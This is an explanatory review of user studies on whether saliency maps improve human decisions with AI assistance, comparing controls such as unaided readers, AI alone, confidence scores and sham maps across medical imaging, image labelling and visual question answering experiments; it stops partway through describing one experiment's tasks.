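Chu and colleagues could calculate the AI-alone figure directly because their network's prediction was a guess at the age, but the figure depended on which photographs they used. The network's average error was 5.24 years on its standard test set and 8.5 years in the experiment, where the researchers had sampled all ages equally and older faces led to larger errors. People with the real map erred by 0.5 years less than the AI did on the experiment's photographs, but would appear to do 2.8 years worse if compared with the 5.24 figure.

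Nguyen and colleagues' AI-alone figure instead comes from their rule of accepting a label if its confidence score reaches a threshold, T. A decision counts as correct if the rule accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the highest accuracy:

| Threshold T | Everyday photographs (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
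| 0.05 (accepts almost everything) | 73.40 | 77.37 |
| 0.50 | 80.56 | 81.14 |
| 0.55 | 80.79 | 81.07 |
| 0.95 (rejects most labels) | 64.83 | 55.93 |

The Grad-CAM group scored 88.77% on everyday photographs, 8.0 points above the best confidence threshold and 15.4 points above a rule that accepts nearly every label. On dogs, the group scored 79.8%, which is 1.4 points below the best threshold but 2.4 points above the other rule. Whether people with maps outperform the AI can therefore depend on how well the researchers' rule uses the AI's confidence.

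Nguyen and colleagues chose the strongest version of the rule, which makes the test fairer. But they calculated its accuracy on nearly all the photographs, while the estimates for people cover only the six bins. The bins leave out about a fifth of the images, those with a confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. This makes the AI look worse than it would if it were tested on the same images as people.

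The paper's own figures imply that the AI alone would score about 84.8% on the everyday photographs in the bins, not 80.79%. By definition, at a threshold of 0.55 the AI classifies every easy image correctly and every hard image incorrectly. Easy images make up 75.2% of these photographs. Medium images make up another 17.3%, and the published threshold results imply that the AI classifies slightly more than half of them correctly, which adds about 9.6 points.

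| Group, natural mix of everyday photographs | Accuracy | Lead over AI alone as published (80.79%) | Lead over AI alone on the same images (about 84.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-only | 84.79% | 4.0 points | About 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 88.77% | 8.0 points | About 4 points |

Nguyen and colleagues credit the maps with only half of the improvement over AI alone, because people who saw just the confidence score already seemed to gain 4 points. When the comparison uses matching images, that 4-point gain disappears, leaving only the maps' uncertain advantage over the confidence score.

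For dogs, the same correction raises the AI-alone figure from 81.1% to about 85%. Only the group with the nearest examples beat the published figure, and its 82.9% is about 2 points below the corrected one. The Grad-CAM group was 1.4 points below the published figure and is about 5 points below the corrected one.

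## Does "no explanation" mean no AI, or AI without the map?

Doctors who see an AI's answer and a saliency map usually read medical images more accurately than doctors who work alone, but most of the gain comes from the AI's answer. If a study compares them only with unaided doctors, the whole gain can look like an effect of the map.

The clearest evidence comes from reader studies, including three in which doctors interpreted images unaided, with the AI's output, and with both the output and a map. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on MRI scans.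 In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists to look for early retinopathy.

| Study | Outcome | Unaided | AI without map | AI with map | Added by the AI's output (points) | Added by the map (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% | 8.1 | 1.2 |
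| Jin and colleagues | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 14.7 | 2.8 |

The map's measured benefit is 9.3, 6.0 and 17.5 points when the comparison is with unaided doctors. It is between an eighth and a sixth of that when the comparison is with doctors who had the AI's output without the map, and none of the studies is precise enough to distinguish these small gains from zero. The AI-without-map condition also differs between studies. The neurosurgeons saw only the AI's answer, while both groups of ophthalmologists also saw its confidence score.

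### Diseased and healthy eyes

Sayres and colleagues used 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The sensitivity in the table is the share of eyes with moderate or worse disease that the doctors identified. Specificity is the share of the other eyes that they correctly cleared. It fell slightly, from 96.6% unaided to 96.1% with the AI's scores and 95.5% with both the scores and the map.

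Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* describes one photograph in which two of three unaided doctors missed sight-threatening disease, but all three doctors who saw the AI's scores without a map caught it.

The map was more useful for diseased eyes than the overall results suggest. Another version of the study's abstract, which Google Research lists under Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), covers nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. On diseased eyes, the doctors chose the correct one of five grades 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with the scores, and 61.5% with the scores and map. The map added 4.6 points of the 14.0-point gain, though each average has a margin of about 5.5 points. It helped most when the AI was unsure, when the photograph was poor, and when advanced disease had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment.

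Doctors with the scores and map did significantly worse on healthy eyes than unaided doctors, so the value of the map depends on how many of the eyes are diseased. In the main results, the map raised sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowered specificity by 0.6, so it would increase the number of correct decisions only if more than a third of the eyes had moderate or worse disease. Only 27% of the Californian screening photographs that Djoumessi and colleagues used to develop their model showed any retinopathy. A clinic might still accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

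Djoumessi and colleagues used a different kind of map. Their network divides the photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each for signs of disease and averages the scores to reach its answer. The map shows these scores, so it is part of the calculation, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs one afterwards. Doctors saw it as up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious patches. The results again differ by the state of the eye:

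| Photographs | Unaided | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease (calculated from the other figures) | 78% | 82% | 81% |

The boxes seem to have helped with mild disease, where the signs are tiny and easy to overlook, but neither the 11.7-point gain nor the small loss on healthy eyes was significant. Djoumessi and colleagues credit the highlighted regions with improving accuracy in difficult cases, but this is true only in comparison with unaided doctors. They also report a 17.5% improvement for mild disease, but that figure is the percentage-point gain over unaided doctors for all the photographs. The gain for mild disease was 25.0 points, and more than half of it came from the prediction and confidence score.

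The stronger result is for speed. Doctors were significantly faster with the map's boxes, taking 11.7 seconds per photograph, than with the AI's output alone, which took them 15.9 seconds. Unaided, they took 15.2 seconds. Practice may explain part of the gain, since Djoumessi and colleagues do not report varying the order of the three tasks. In the experiment by Sayres and colleagues, the AI's help slowed doctors down, but they sped up over time, most of all with the map.

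### How neurosurgeons changed their decisions

The neurosurgeons had to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, from lower-grade gliomas. For each of 25 scans, they first answered on their own. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing a map. Jin and colleagues had chosen the mapping method from 16 candidates because it reflected the network's decisions most faithfully.

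They recorded 759 decisions with each kind of help. Their counts show how often the doctors were right, depending on whether the AI was:

| | Unaided | With the AI's answer | With answer and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 (86.0%) | 612 (91.3%) | 616 (91.9%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56.2%) | 42 (47.2%) | 43 (48.3%) |
| All (759 decisions) | 626 (82.5%) | 654 (86.2%) | 659 (86.8%) |

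After seeing the AI's answer, doctors corrected 36 mistakes and abandoned eight correct judgements, in every case by switching to it. The map led to only 13 more changes, nine of them correct. On balance, it helped doctors regain just one of the eight correct judgements they had lost to the AI's errors. Jin and colleagues suggest that the map gave no reasons or clinical descriptions that would help doctors recognise a wrong answer.

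The totals in this table are lower than the published averages of 87.7% and 88.5% because those averages give each participant equal weight. Six participants stopped early, four of them after only two or three scans.

The map also had few decisions left to improve. By the time it appeared, doctors and the AI disagreed on only 100 of the 759 decisions, and in another 47 they made the same mistake. The fixed order may have affected the result in either direction. A third look at a scan gives doctors another chance to notice something, but doctors who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds.

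### When the AI is wrong

An unaided control can also make a map look harmful when the AI's advice caused the harm. In a mammography experiment published in July 2026, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. If a map had accompanied that advice, a comparison with unaided radiologists would have attributed the drop to the map, even if the map had made the drop smaller.

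Another experiment from 2026 suggests that maps can reduce such damage. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with an AI, and with the AI and Grad-CAM maps, in sessions at least a month apart. They secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the altered advice before deciding followed it in 36.1% of cases without the map and 17.8% with it. When they had already decided, they switched to the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases without the map and 17.2% with it.

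A study with only an unaided control could not have shown this benefit, because people cannot over-rely on advice they never see. But the method may have made the errors unusually easy to spot. Pesapane and colleagues altered the AI's recommendations, so the maps may still have reflected its original assessment and clashed with the altered recommendation. When a network makes a real mistake, its map shows the evidence behind that mistake. The session with maps also came last, after the radiologists had worked with the AI.

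The experiment's accuracy figures are less informative about the map because they don't separate its effect from that of the AI's advice. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and the map.

### Studies with a missing condition

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) showed four radiologists the saliency map before the AI's prediction. The radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious breast lesions were benign or malignant. They were right 75.0% of the time unaided, 75.3% with the map alone, and 77.8% once they also had the AI's prediction and its certainty. Only the last result was significantly better than unaided reading.

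The map alone apparently had very little effect, whichever of the paper's conflicting figures is used. The reported sensitivity of 76.3% and specificity of 76.7% imply an accuracy of about 76.5%, not 75.3%. Jungmann and colleagues also report that 55% of the changes radiologists made because of the map alone were wrong, which would mean a slight loss in accuracy.

The experiment had no condition with the AI's prediction and certainty but without the map, so it cannot show whether the map contributed to the final 77.8%. The map may have helped, since the radiologists said they changed their minds when the AI was 70–80% certain and the map looked plausible, but they might have done just as well with only the prediction and its certainty. Jungmann and colleagues' title credits the improvement to "transparency and interpretability measures", although the radiologists were also given the AI's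 answer.

The same difficulty arises with other kinds of explanation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (2024), nine radiologists read breast ultrasound images first unaided, then with both the AI's estimate of the cancer risk and matching example images. Their readings improved, but it is unclear which of the two helped. Müller left out the target-detection experiments for the same reason.

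Many clinical researchers do not set out to separate the effect of a saliency map from the effect of AI assistance as a whole. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, from June 2026, compared ten radiology residents' readings before and after they saw an AI's output. Their sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. This is useful evidence about AI assistance, but it does not show whether any particular part of the display was necessary.

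### Chance as a control

Random guessing is an even weaker control, because an unaided person usually knows something about the image. HIVE, a set of experiments by Kim and colleagues (2022), included a task that removed this advantage by hiding the names of the possible answers, so people without the maps could do no better than chance.

A result above chance in such a task shows that the maps convey some information, but that information may be only the AI's answer. If the map for one candidate looks more convincing than the others, people can infer which label the AI favours and choose it. This would fit Müller's observation that the maps in HIVE helped only when the AI was right. Hiding the AI's answer may therefore not be enough to separate the value of the map from the value of the prediction.

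The usual figure for chance can also be too low, because always giving the more common answer may score much higher without looking at the image. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, 18 of the 25 scans showed glioblastoma, so always choosing it would have scored 72%. Djoumessi and colleagues used twice as many diseased eyes as healthy ones. Calling every eye diseased would have scored 66.7%, more than the 61.1% unaided ophthalmologists achieved. That strategy would do very badly in ordinary screening, where most eyes are healthy.

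### The AI alone as a reference point

When the AI is better than the doctor, the AI alone is a much harder standard to beat than chance or an unaided doctor:

| Study and outcome | Unaided | AI alone | AI without map | AI with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taly and colleagues, exact grade on diseased eyes | 47.5% | 57.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, accuracy | 82.5% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
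| Djoumessi and colleagues, accuracy | 61.1% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Jungmann and colleagues, accuracy | 75.0% | 73.0% | – | 77.8% |

The AI-alone figure for Jungmann and colleagues is calculated from the network's sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 70%. Doctors with the map scored higher than the AI in all four rows, but none of the leads is clearly larger than its margin of error. If every decision counts equally, the neurosurgeons' half-point lead disappears, with 86.8% of their decisions correct compared with 88.3% of the AI's.

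Expertise matters too. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that, with help, general ophthalmologists in the study by Sayres and colleagues only matched the AI, while retina specialists began to outperform it.

The choice of images also determines how accurate the AI appears. For each grade of disease, Djoumessi and colleagues chose 15 photographs the AI had classified correctly and 5 it had got wrong, fixing its accuracy at 75%. The same network was right 90.6% of the time on its full test set, so doctors who beat it in the experiment would not necessarily beat it in a clinic.

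As AI models improve, people find it harder to add anything. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of cases in which the person is right when the AI is right, and *c* the share in which the person is right when the AI is wrong. The person's accuracy with the AI's help is then:

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

This is higher than *a* only if the AI's errors that the person corrects, (1 − *a*) × *c*, outnumber the AI's correct answers that the person overrides, *a* × (1 − *r*). For the neurosurgeons with maps, *r* was 91.9% and *c* was 48.3%. At those rates, they would improve on any AI with an accuracy below about 86%. They would reach 81% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, but only 90% with one that was right 95% of the time.

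Doctors would probably trust a better AI more and overrule it less often, which would bring their accuracy closer to the AI's but not necessarily above it. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes the contest between doctors and machines at detection as "increasingly settled" in narrow tasks. Where the law or hospital policy requires a doctor to decide, a map could still be useful if doctors did better with it than without it, even if they did worse than the AI alone.

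### When an unaided control is the right one

An unaided control is often the best choice for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system. The hospital will get the prediction, the map and the rest of the software together, so it needs to know whether the whole package improves on current practice. It may not matter which part causes any improvement.

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) studied such a change at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain. General practitioners there examine photographs of the retina and refer suspicious cases to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, an AI has recommended whether to refer each patient and highlighted lesions when it recommends referral for retinopathy. The system also enhances the photographs, lets doctors sort their worklist by risk, and writes the report if the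 doctor accepts its recommendation.

Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened afterwards. Three of the four general practitioners changed their referral decisions and became more sensitive to signs of disease. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes over those years may have contributed. Even a perfect trial of the same two options would measure the effect of the whole system, so a supplier could not cite it as evidence that the highlights help.

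If the hospital can switch the highlights off, or if they cost extra or slow doctors down, it should instead use the same system without highlights as the control.

Another question is whether the first doctor is needed at all. The general practitioners often rejected the AI's proposals to refer a patient, but an ophthalmologist who checked a sample of these cases found that 93% warranted referral. Pinto and colleagues estimate that letting the AI do the first screening alone would have cut the number of cases for doctors to view by a factor of 4.27, without missing any sight-threatening disease that a general practitioner had referred. The estimate can't include disease that both the AI and the general practitioner missed.

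## Do saliency maps help once people see the AI's confidence?

There is little evidence that saliency maps make people more accurate once they can also see the AI's confidence score. The largest relevant experiment found no gain, but it used highlighted words in text instead of maps on images. In several image experiments cited on this question, people never saw a score for the answer they were judging. The clearest gain comes from a small study that measured how well people learn an AI's general strengths and weaknesses.

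### Why confidence is a demanding control

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are correct. When people who know their own accuracy disagree with the AI, they can then accept its answer if the score is higher than their own chance of being right, and otherwise keep their own answer. To improve on this rule, a saliency map has to expose errors that the score does not, such as wrong answers given with high confidence, or draw attention to something in the image that people overlooked.

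Suppose a person and an AI each sort the same 100 photographs into two categories. The AI gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. Its confidence scores are calibrated, so it gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. The person is right 75% of the time in both sets, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

A person who sees only the AI's answers does best by accepting them all, because the AI is slightly more accurate overall than the person. This gets 78 of the 100 photographs right. A person who also sees the AI's confidence scores can accept the 60 confident answers, of which 54 are right, and judge the other 40 photographs alone, getting 30 right, for a total of 84.

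Now add one of two invented maps. Map A highlights the background instead of the object in all 40 low-confidence photographs and in no others. Map B highlights the background in three of the six photographs where the AI is confident but wrong, and in no others. A person who has learned what these odd maps mean would get these results:

| Correct answers out of 100 (invented numbers) | No map | Map A | Map B |
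|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 78 | 84 | 81 |
| With the score | 84 | 84 | 87 |

Map A has a measured benefit of 6 points over a prediction-only control but none over a confidence-only control, because it carries the same information as the confidence score. Map B has a measured benefit of 3 points over either control.

The confidence score is useful here only because the person also knows something about the right category. Someone with no such knowledge would accept every answer, whatever its score, and get 78 right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws the same distinction between the value of an AI's output alone and its value when combined with the person's information.

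A confidence score can be calibrated without being useful. If an AI is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help people decide which answers to accept. A demanding control condition needs scores that are clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### What a two-by-two design can show

For each map, the table above has the structure of a two-by-two design, in which four groups see neither aid, only the map, only the score, or both. Researchers can then calculate the map's gain twice, once among people without the score and once among people with it. The difference between these two gains is the interaction:

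interaction = (both − score only) − (map only − neither)

For map A, the interaction is 0 − 6 = −6 points, and a negative interaction means that the two aids overlap. For map B, it is 3 − 3 = 0, so the map is equally useful with and without the score. A positive interaction would mean that the aids work better together, perhaps because a low score prompts people to examine the map more carefully.

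Researchers often report the map's main effect, which is its average gain across both rows. For map A this is 3 points, so readers could think the map helps people who have the score, although it does nothing for them. Interactions are also harder to measure, because with the same number of participants their margin of error is twice as wide as a main effect's.

Many experiments lack one of the four groups. In the 2026 puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, for example, no group saw both the saliency map and the AI's probabilities, so the experiment cannot measure what a map adds for people who already see the probabilities.

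### A large experiment with highlighted words

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) used a confidence-only control because most models already produce a confidence score and because earlier research had found that people make better decisions when they can see how uncertain a prediction is. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each group after screening.

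Participants did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that contributed most to the AI's answer, the textual equivalent of a saliency map. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument written by an expert.

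In many earlier studies, the AI was so much better than people that participants would have done best to accept all its answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people were in pilot tests. The AI's confidence scores for the reviews were badly calibrated at first, so the researchers rescaled them to match how often the AI was right on a separate set of reviews. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right and earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by simply accepting the AI's answers.

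These are the results for beer reviews:

| Condition | Accuracy | Lead of the group with highlights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 82% | 6 |
| AI alone | 84% | 4 |
| AI's answer and confidence | 89% | −1 |
| AI's answer, confidence and highlights | 88% | – |

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, and adding highlights had no measurable benefit. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 1.5 points for the effect of the highlights, so a gain of more than about 1 point is unlikely. Bansal and colleagues again found no significant difference between the explanation and confidence-only groups on the book reviews and the logic questions.

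The overall result combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They made the AI's answer more convincing in both cases. On the book reviews, people with highlights did about 5% better than the confidence-only group even when the AI was wrong. Most unaided people got those reviews right, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

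The researchers also tried to reduce over-reliance by adapting the explanation to the AI's confidence. When confidence was below its median, they highlighted evidence for both answers instead of only the AI's. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy, which also depends on whether they can find the right answer after rejecting the AI's.

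It is uncertain how well these results carry over to images. Highlights may be more likely to help in text, because a highlighted word such as "stale" has a clear meaning, unlike a highlighted patch of fur. But they may also do more harm there. Bansal and colleagues note that a reader could stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss a negative ending, whereas people can take in most photographs at a glance.

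The experiment had no group that saw the highlights without the score, so it cannot show whether the highlights failed because they duplicated the score, as map A did, or because they were of no use on their own.

### Maps and scores on example images

Alqaraawi and colleagues used the full two-by-two design in their experiment with cats and horses. People who saw maps correctly predicted the network's output for 60.7% of the new photographs, compared with 55.1% for people without maps. This difference was just significant (p = 0.045). Neither the scores nor their interaction with the maps had a significant effect.

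The scores in this experiment were bar charts of the ten categories the network rated highest. Like the maps, they appeared only beside the example photographs. The experiment therefore tests whether scores help people learn how a network behaves. Although its result seems to favor maps over scores, it doesn't show whether a map adds anything when people use a score to decide whether to accept an answer.

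The results are also imprecise. With 64 people in four groups, the interaction has a margin of error of about 11 points, so maps could be much more or much less useful with scores than without them. The main effect of 5.6 points is less than one extra correct prediction in 14. Even people with maps scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 new photographs, four times wrongly.

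### Questions about photographs

Other experiments used visual question answering, in which an AI answers a written question about a photograph, such as "What color is the umbrella?" For *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues recruited 280 people to predict either whether an AI would answer correctly or its exact answer.

Some participants saw a bar chart of the AI's confidence in its top five answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw a Grad-CAM map or an attention map, which shows how much weight the model gives each area of the photograph when it answers. None of these aids made a significant difference to how accurately people predicted whether the AI would be right. But people who first practised on 50 photographs, and were told each time whether the AI had been right, were 75.8% accurate, compared with 62.7%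 without feedback.

This experiment does not show what a saliency map adds to a confidence score either, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the two aids to different groups. The score was also a weak comparison, because a rule based on the AI's confidence in its top answer was correct 60% of the time at predicting whether the AI would be right, barely better than the 58.3% from always predicting that it would be right.

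The maps seem to have contained more information than people could use. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the AI's failures from the question and the photograph, and it was right 65% of the time. When they gave it the Grad-CAM map instead of the photograph, its accuracy rose to 73%. A null result in a user study can therefore mean that people failed to interpret an informative map.

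In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether an AI would correctly answer questions about photographs. The groups with explanations, most of which included attention maps or highlighted objects, predicted better than the control group, but the difference was significant only for questions the AI got wrong. People saw the AI's answer and confidence only after making each prediction, so the control group had to rely on the photograph, the question and whatever they had learned from earlier rounds.

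A second experiment from the same year did have a confidence-only control. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, showed everyone the AI's top five answers, their probabilities and an overall confidence score. Half the participants also saw attention maps. After every four questions, people ranked how well the AI had handled questions about actions, objects, attributes and counting. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these rankings and the AI's true strengths, where 1 means a perfect match:

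| AI model | Correlation, confidence-only | Correlation, confidence and attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| More accurate model | 0.611 | 0.921 |

The difference was significant only for the more accurate model. This is the best evidence that a map can add something to a confidence score, but each group had only ten people. The confidence-only group for the more accurate model did worse than the one for the simpler model, so part of the 0.31 gain may come from an unusually weak control group. People with maps also had to rate how helpful each one was, which may have made them study the questions more closely. The task was to judge which types of question the AI handles well, which differs from deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

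### Maps that work against the score

A map could also lead people to trust the AI at the wrong times. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 659 people each identified one handwritten digit with the help of an AI's answer. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or another explanation. The researchers estimated the AI's uncertainty by running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied.

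Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the map lowered the odds that people agreed with the AI by about 70% when it was confident and raised them about fivefold when it was unsure. A calibrated confidence score should have the opposite effect. People with maps were still not significantly more or less accurate than people without an explanation.

The pattern may not generalize. Cau and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each level of confidence, so trusting the confident answers more would not have made people more accurate. They also used different digits for each kind of explanation, so each of the two results for maps is based on only four digits.

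Müller lists this experiment among the comparisons with confidence scores, but participants never saw the AI's confidence, so the control was prediction-only. Most could not infer it from the explanations either. When the AI was unsure, only 22.2% of those who saw any kind of explanation judged that it was. Participants also judged their own ability poorly. On hard-to-read digits, only 34.5% reported low confidence in their answer. Many people would therefore struggle to follow the simple rule of comparing the AI's confidence with their own, even if they saw a perfectly calibrated score.

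Müller lists six publications as comparisons with confidence scores. Only two of them, the label-checking experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and the eye-disease experiment by Sayres and colleagues, clearly tested what a saliency map adds when people can see the confidence score for the answer they are judging. Neither publication established an overall gain in accuracy from the maps.

### When the score is a poor rival

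Neural networks' confidence scores are often badly calibrated, and a saliency map that improves on a misleading score might add nothing to a well-calibrated one. Researchers can correct the scores, as Bansal and colleagues did, but their choice of test images can also make a score uninformative. For the unaltered photographs that Nguyen and colleagues used, the AI's labels were right half the time both when its confidence was at least 0.8 and when it was below 0.3. Their confidence-only control was therefore barely harder for saliency maps to beat on those images than a prediction-only control.

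Confidence scores also do little to show what a model has learned. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because its creators had trained it on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Such a classifier can be accurate, confident and well calibrated as long as wolves and snow appear together, so its scores don't show that it will fail on a husky in snow. A saliency map that highlights the snow exposes this weakness. In that experiment, people trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations.

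The cat and horse experiment supports the same conclusion. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. Localised features that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of the answers from people with maps and 54.6% from people without them. Showing scores made no significant difference. This shows that maps directed people's attention, but not that the network responded to the features they named.

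Müller found that the evidence for saliency maps is most consistent in tasks where people look for a model's faults or biases. In two publications, for instance, people with maps were less likely to recommend a biased AI for sale. But they did not reject it completely, and in another experiment people with maps could not always tell whether an AI relied on the picture or on a caption printed in it. If a map helps people more than a confidence score does in such a task, this confirms that location matters, but it is little evidence of whether the map would help a doctor who already has a calibrated score decide about a particular patient.

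### How much could an explanation add?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) tries to estimate the possible benefit of an explanation before testing it on people. Software calculates an explanation from the AI's input and its answer, so an ideal observer who could extract everything relevant from the image would learn nothing new from a saliency map. The same is true of a confidence score calculated from the image. Both can help real people, who overlook things and weigh evidence badly, but only by helping them make better use of the information already in the image.

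Guo and colleagues propose measuring three quantities:

- **Theoretical value:** how much an ideal observer would gain from all the information in the case, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is.
- **Complementary value:** how much of that information people's decisions do not yet reflect.
- **Behavioural value:** how much people's performance actually changes when they get the explanation.

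Guo and colleagues applied this method to the reviews from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The behavioural value of the explanations ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. With one exception among the book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues conclude that this analysis, done beforehand, would have predicted that the explanations would not help. Researchers could do it after a pilot study in which people work without explanations.

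The method gave a different result for fake hotel reviews, which people are bad at spotting. Without explanations, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information, and highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13). An explanation has more room to help when the control group does badly, which is another reason to expect smaller gains over a control group that already sees a good confidence score.

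Guo and colleagues also examined a medical task, deciding whether to order a biopsy using chest X-rays. They simulated doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiology reports. None of the four kinds of explanation they tested, two of which rated the importance of features, added much information of its own to those decisions. However, the comparison did not include a confidence score, and the simulation does not show how real doctors would respond to the explanations.

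Their analysis also challenges Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues point out that information about a model's reliability can be useful even if it reveals nothing about the right answer, because it prompts people to rely on their own knowledge when the model is weak. A confidence score works this way, and a saliency map could too if it looked different when the AI was likely to be wrong.

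*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar measure to design explanations. It found that people improved more with an AI model that provided more information they were not already using. Its explanation method, ILIV-SHAP, shows how each feature of a case affects the amount of this new information in the AI's prediction. For images, this method could produce maps that highlight what people tend to miss, whereas an ordinary saliency map highlights whatever influenced the AI, including things people have already seen.

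## Can an uninformative map serve as a placebo?

Researchers use a sham map, which carries no information about the model, to find out whether people benefit from what a real map shows or merely from having a map. The sham is an imperfect placebo because, unlike an inert sugar pill, it can have an effect of its own by drawing people's eyes to the wrong part of an image. People may then do worse with the sham than with no map, which makes any real map look better by comparison.

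### What a sham map should hold constant

A saliency map gives people a reason to study the image for longer. They may also try harder, or feel more confident, because they believe the AI is helping them. The map also shows them which areas influenced the AI. An ideal placebo map would produce the same attention, viewing time and belief in the AI's help, and leave out only the information about the model.

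With such a sham, the real map's benefit splits into two parts:

mean(map) − mean(no map) = [mean(sham) − mean(no map)] + [mean(map) − mean(sham)]

Subtracting the no-map score from the sham-map score gives the effect of having any map at all, and subtracting the sham-map score from the real-map score gives the effect of the real map's information. This holds only if the sham map is neutral. If it misleads people and lowers their scores by 5 points, the effect of the real map's information will look 5 points larger than it is.

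Researchers have used three kinds of sham, each with its own faults:

| Kind of sham map | What it imitates | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlights | The coloured overlay and the amount of highlighting | People may notice that the highlights make no sense and stop believing in them |
| Map of conspicuous areas, made without the model | A plausible choice of location | It may mark the right area by coincidence, or suggest a wrong theory of how the model works |
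| Map from another model | The style and texture of a real map | The other model may use the same features, which makes its map partly informative, or different ones, which makes it misleading |

The random blobs and flawed-model maps in the age-guessing experiment belong in the first and last rows. The object-detector map in the label-checking experiment belongs in the middle row.

How badly a sham map fails as a placebo depends on the task. A map of conspicuous areas can help people with a task about the image but hurt their performance on a task about the AI. If people are trying to work out what a classifier responds to, highlights on an animal in the image suggest that the classifier responds to the animal, which may be wrong.

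### An experiment with and without a sham

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021, final version 2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues compared real maps with both a sham map and no map. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each of the three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw real maps, made with a different method for each group. Another saw a sham map that marked the eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier, and the last saw no map.

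Participants had to learn to predict how a classifier would sort photographs into two categories. In each of three sessions, they studied five photographs together with the classifier's answers and, in seven of the groups, a map. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs, shown without maps so that a map could not give away the answer. The five examples stayed available during the test, so participants did not have to memorise them.

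The three tasks represented different uses of saliency maps:

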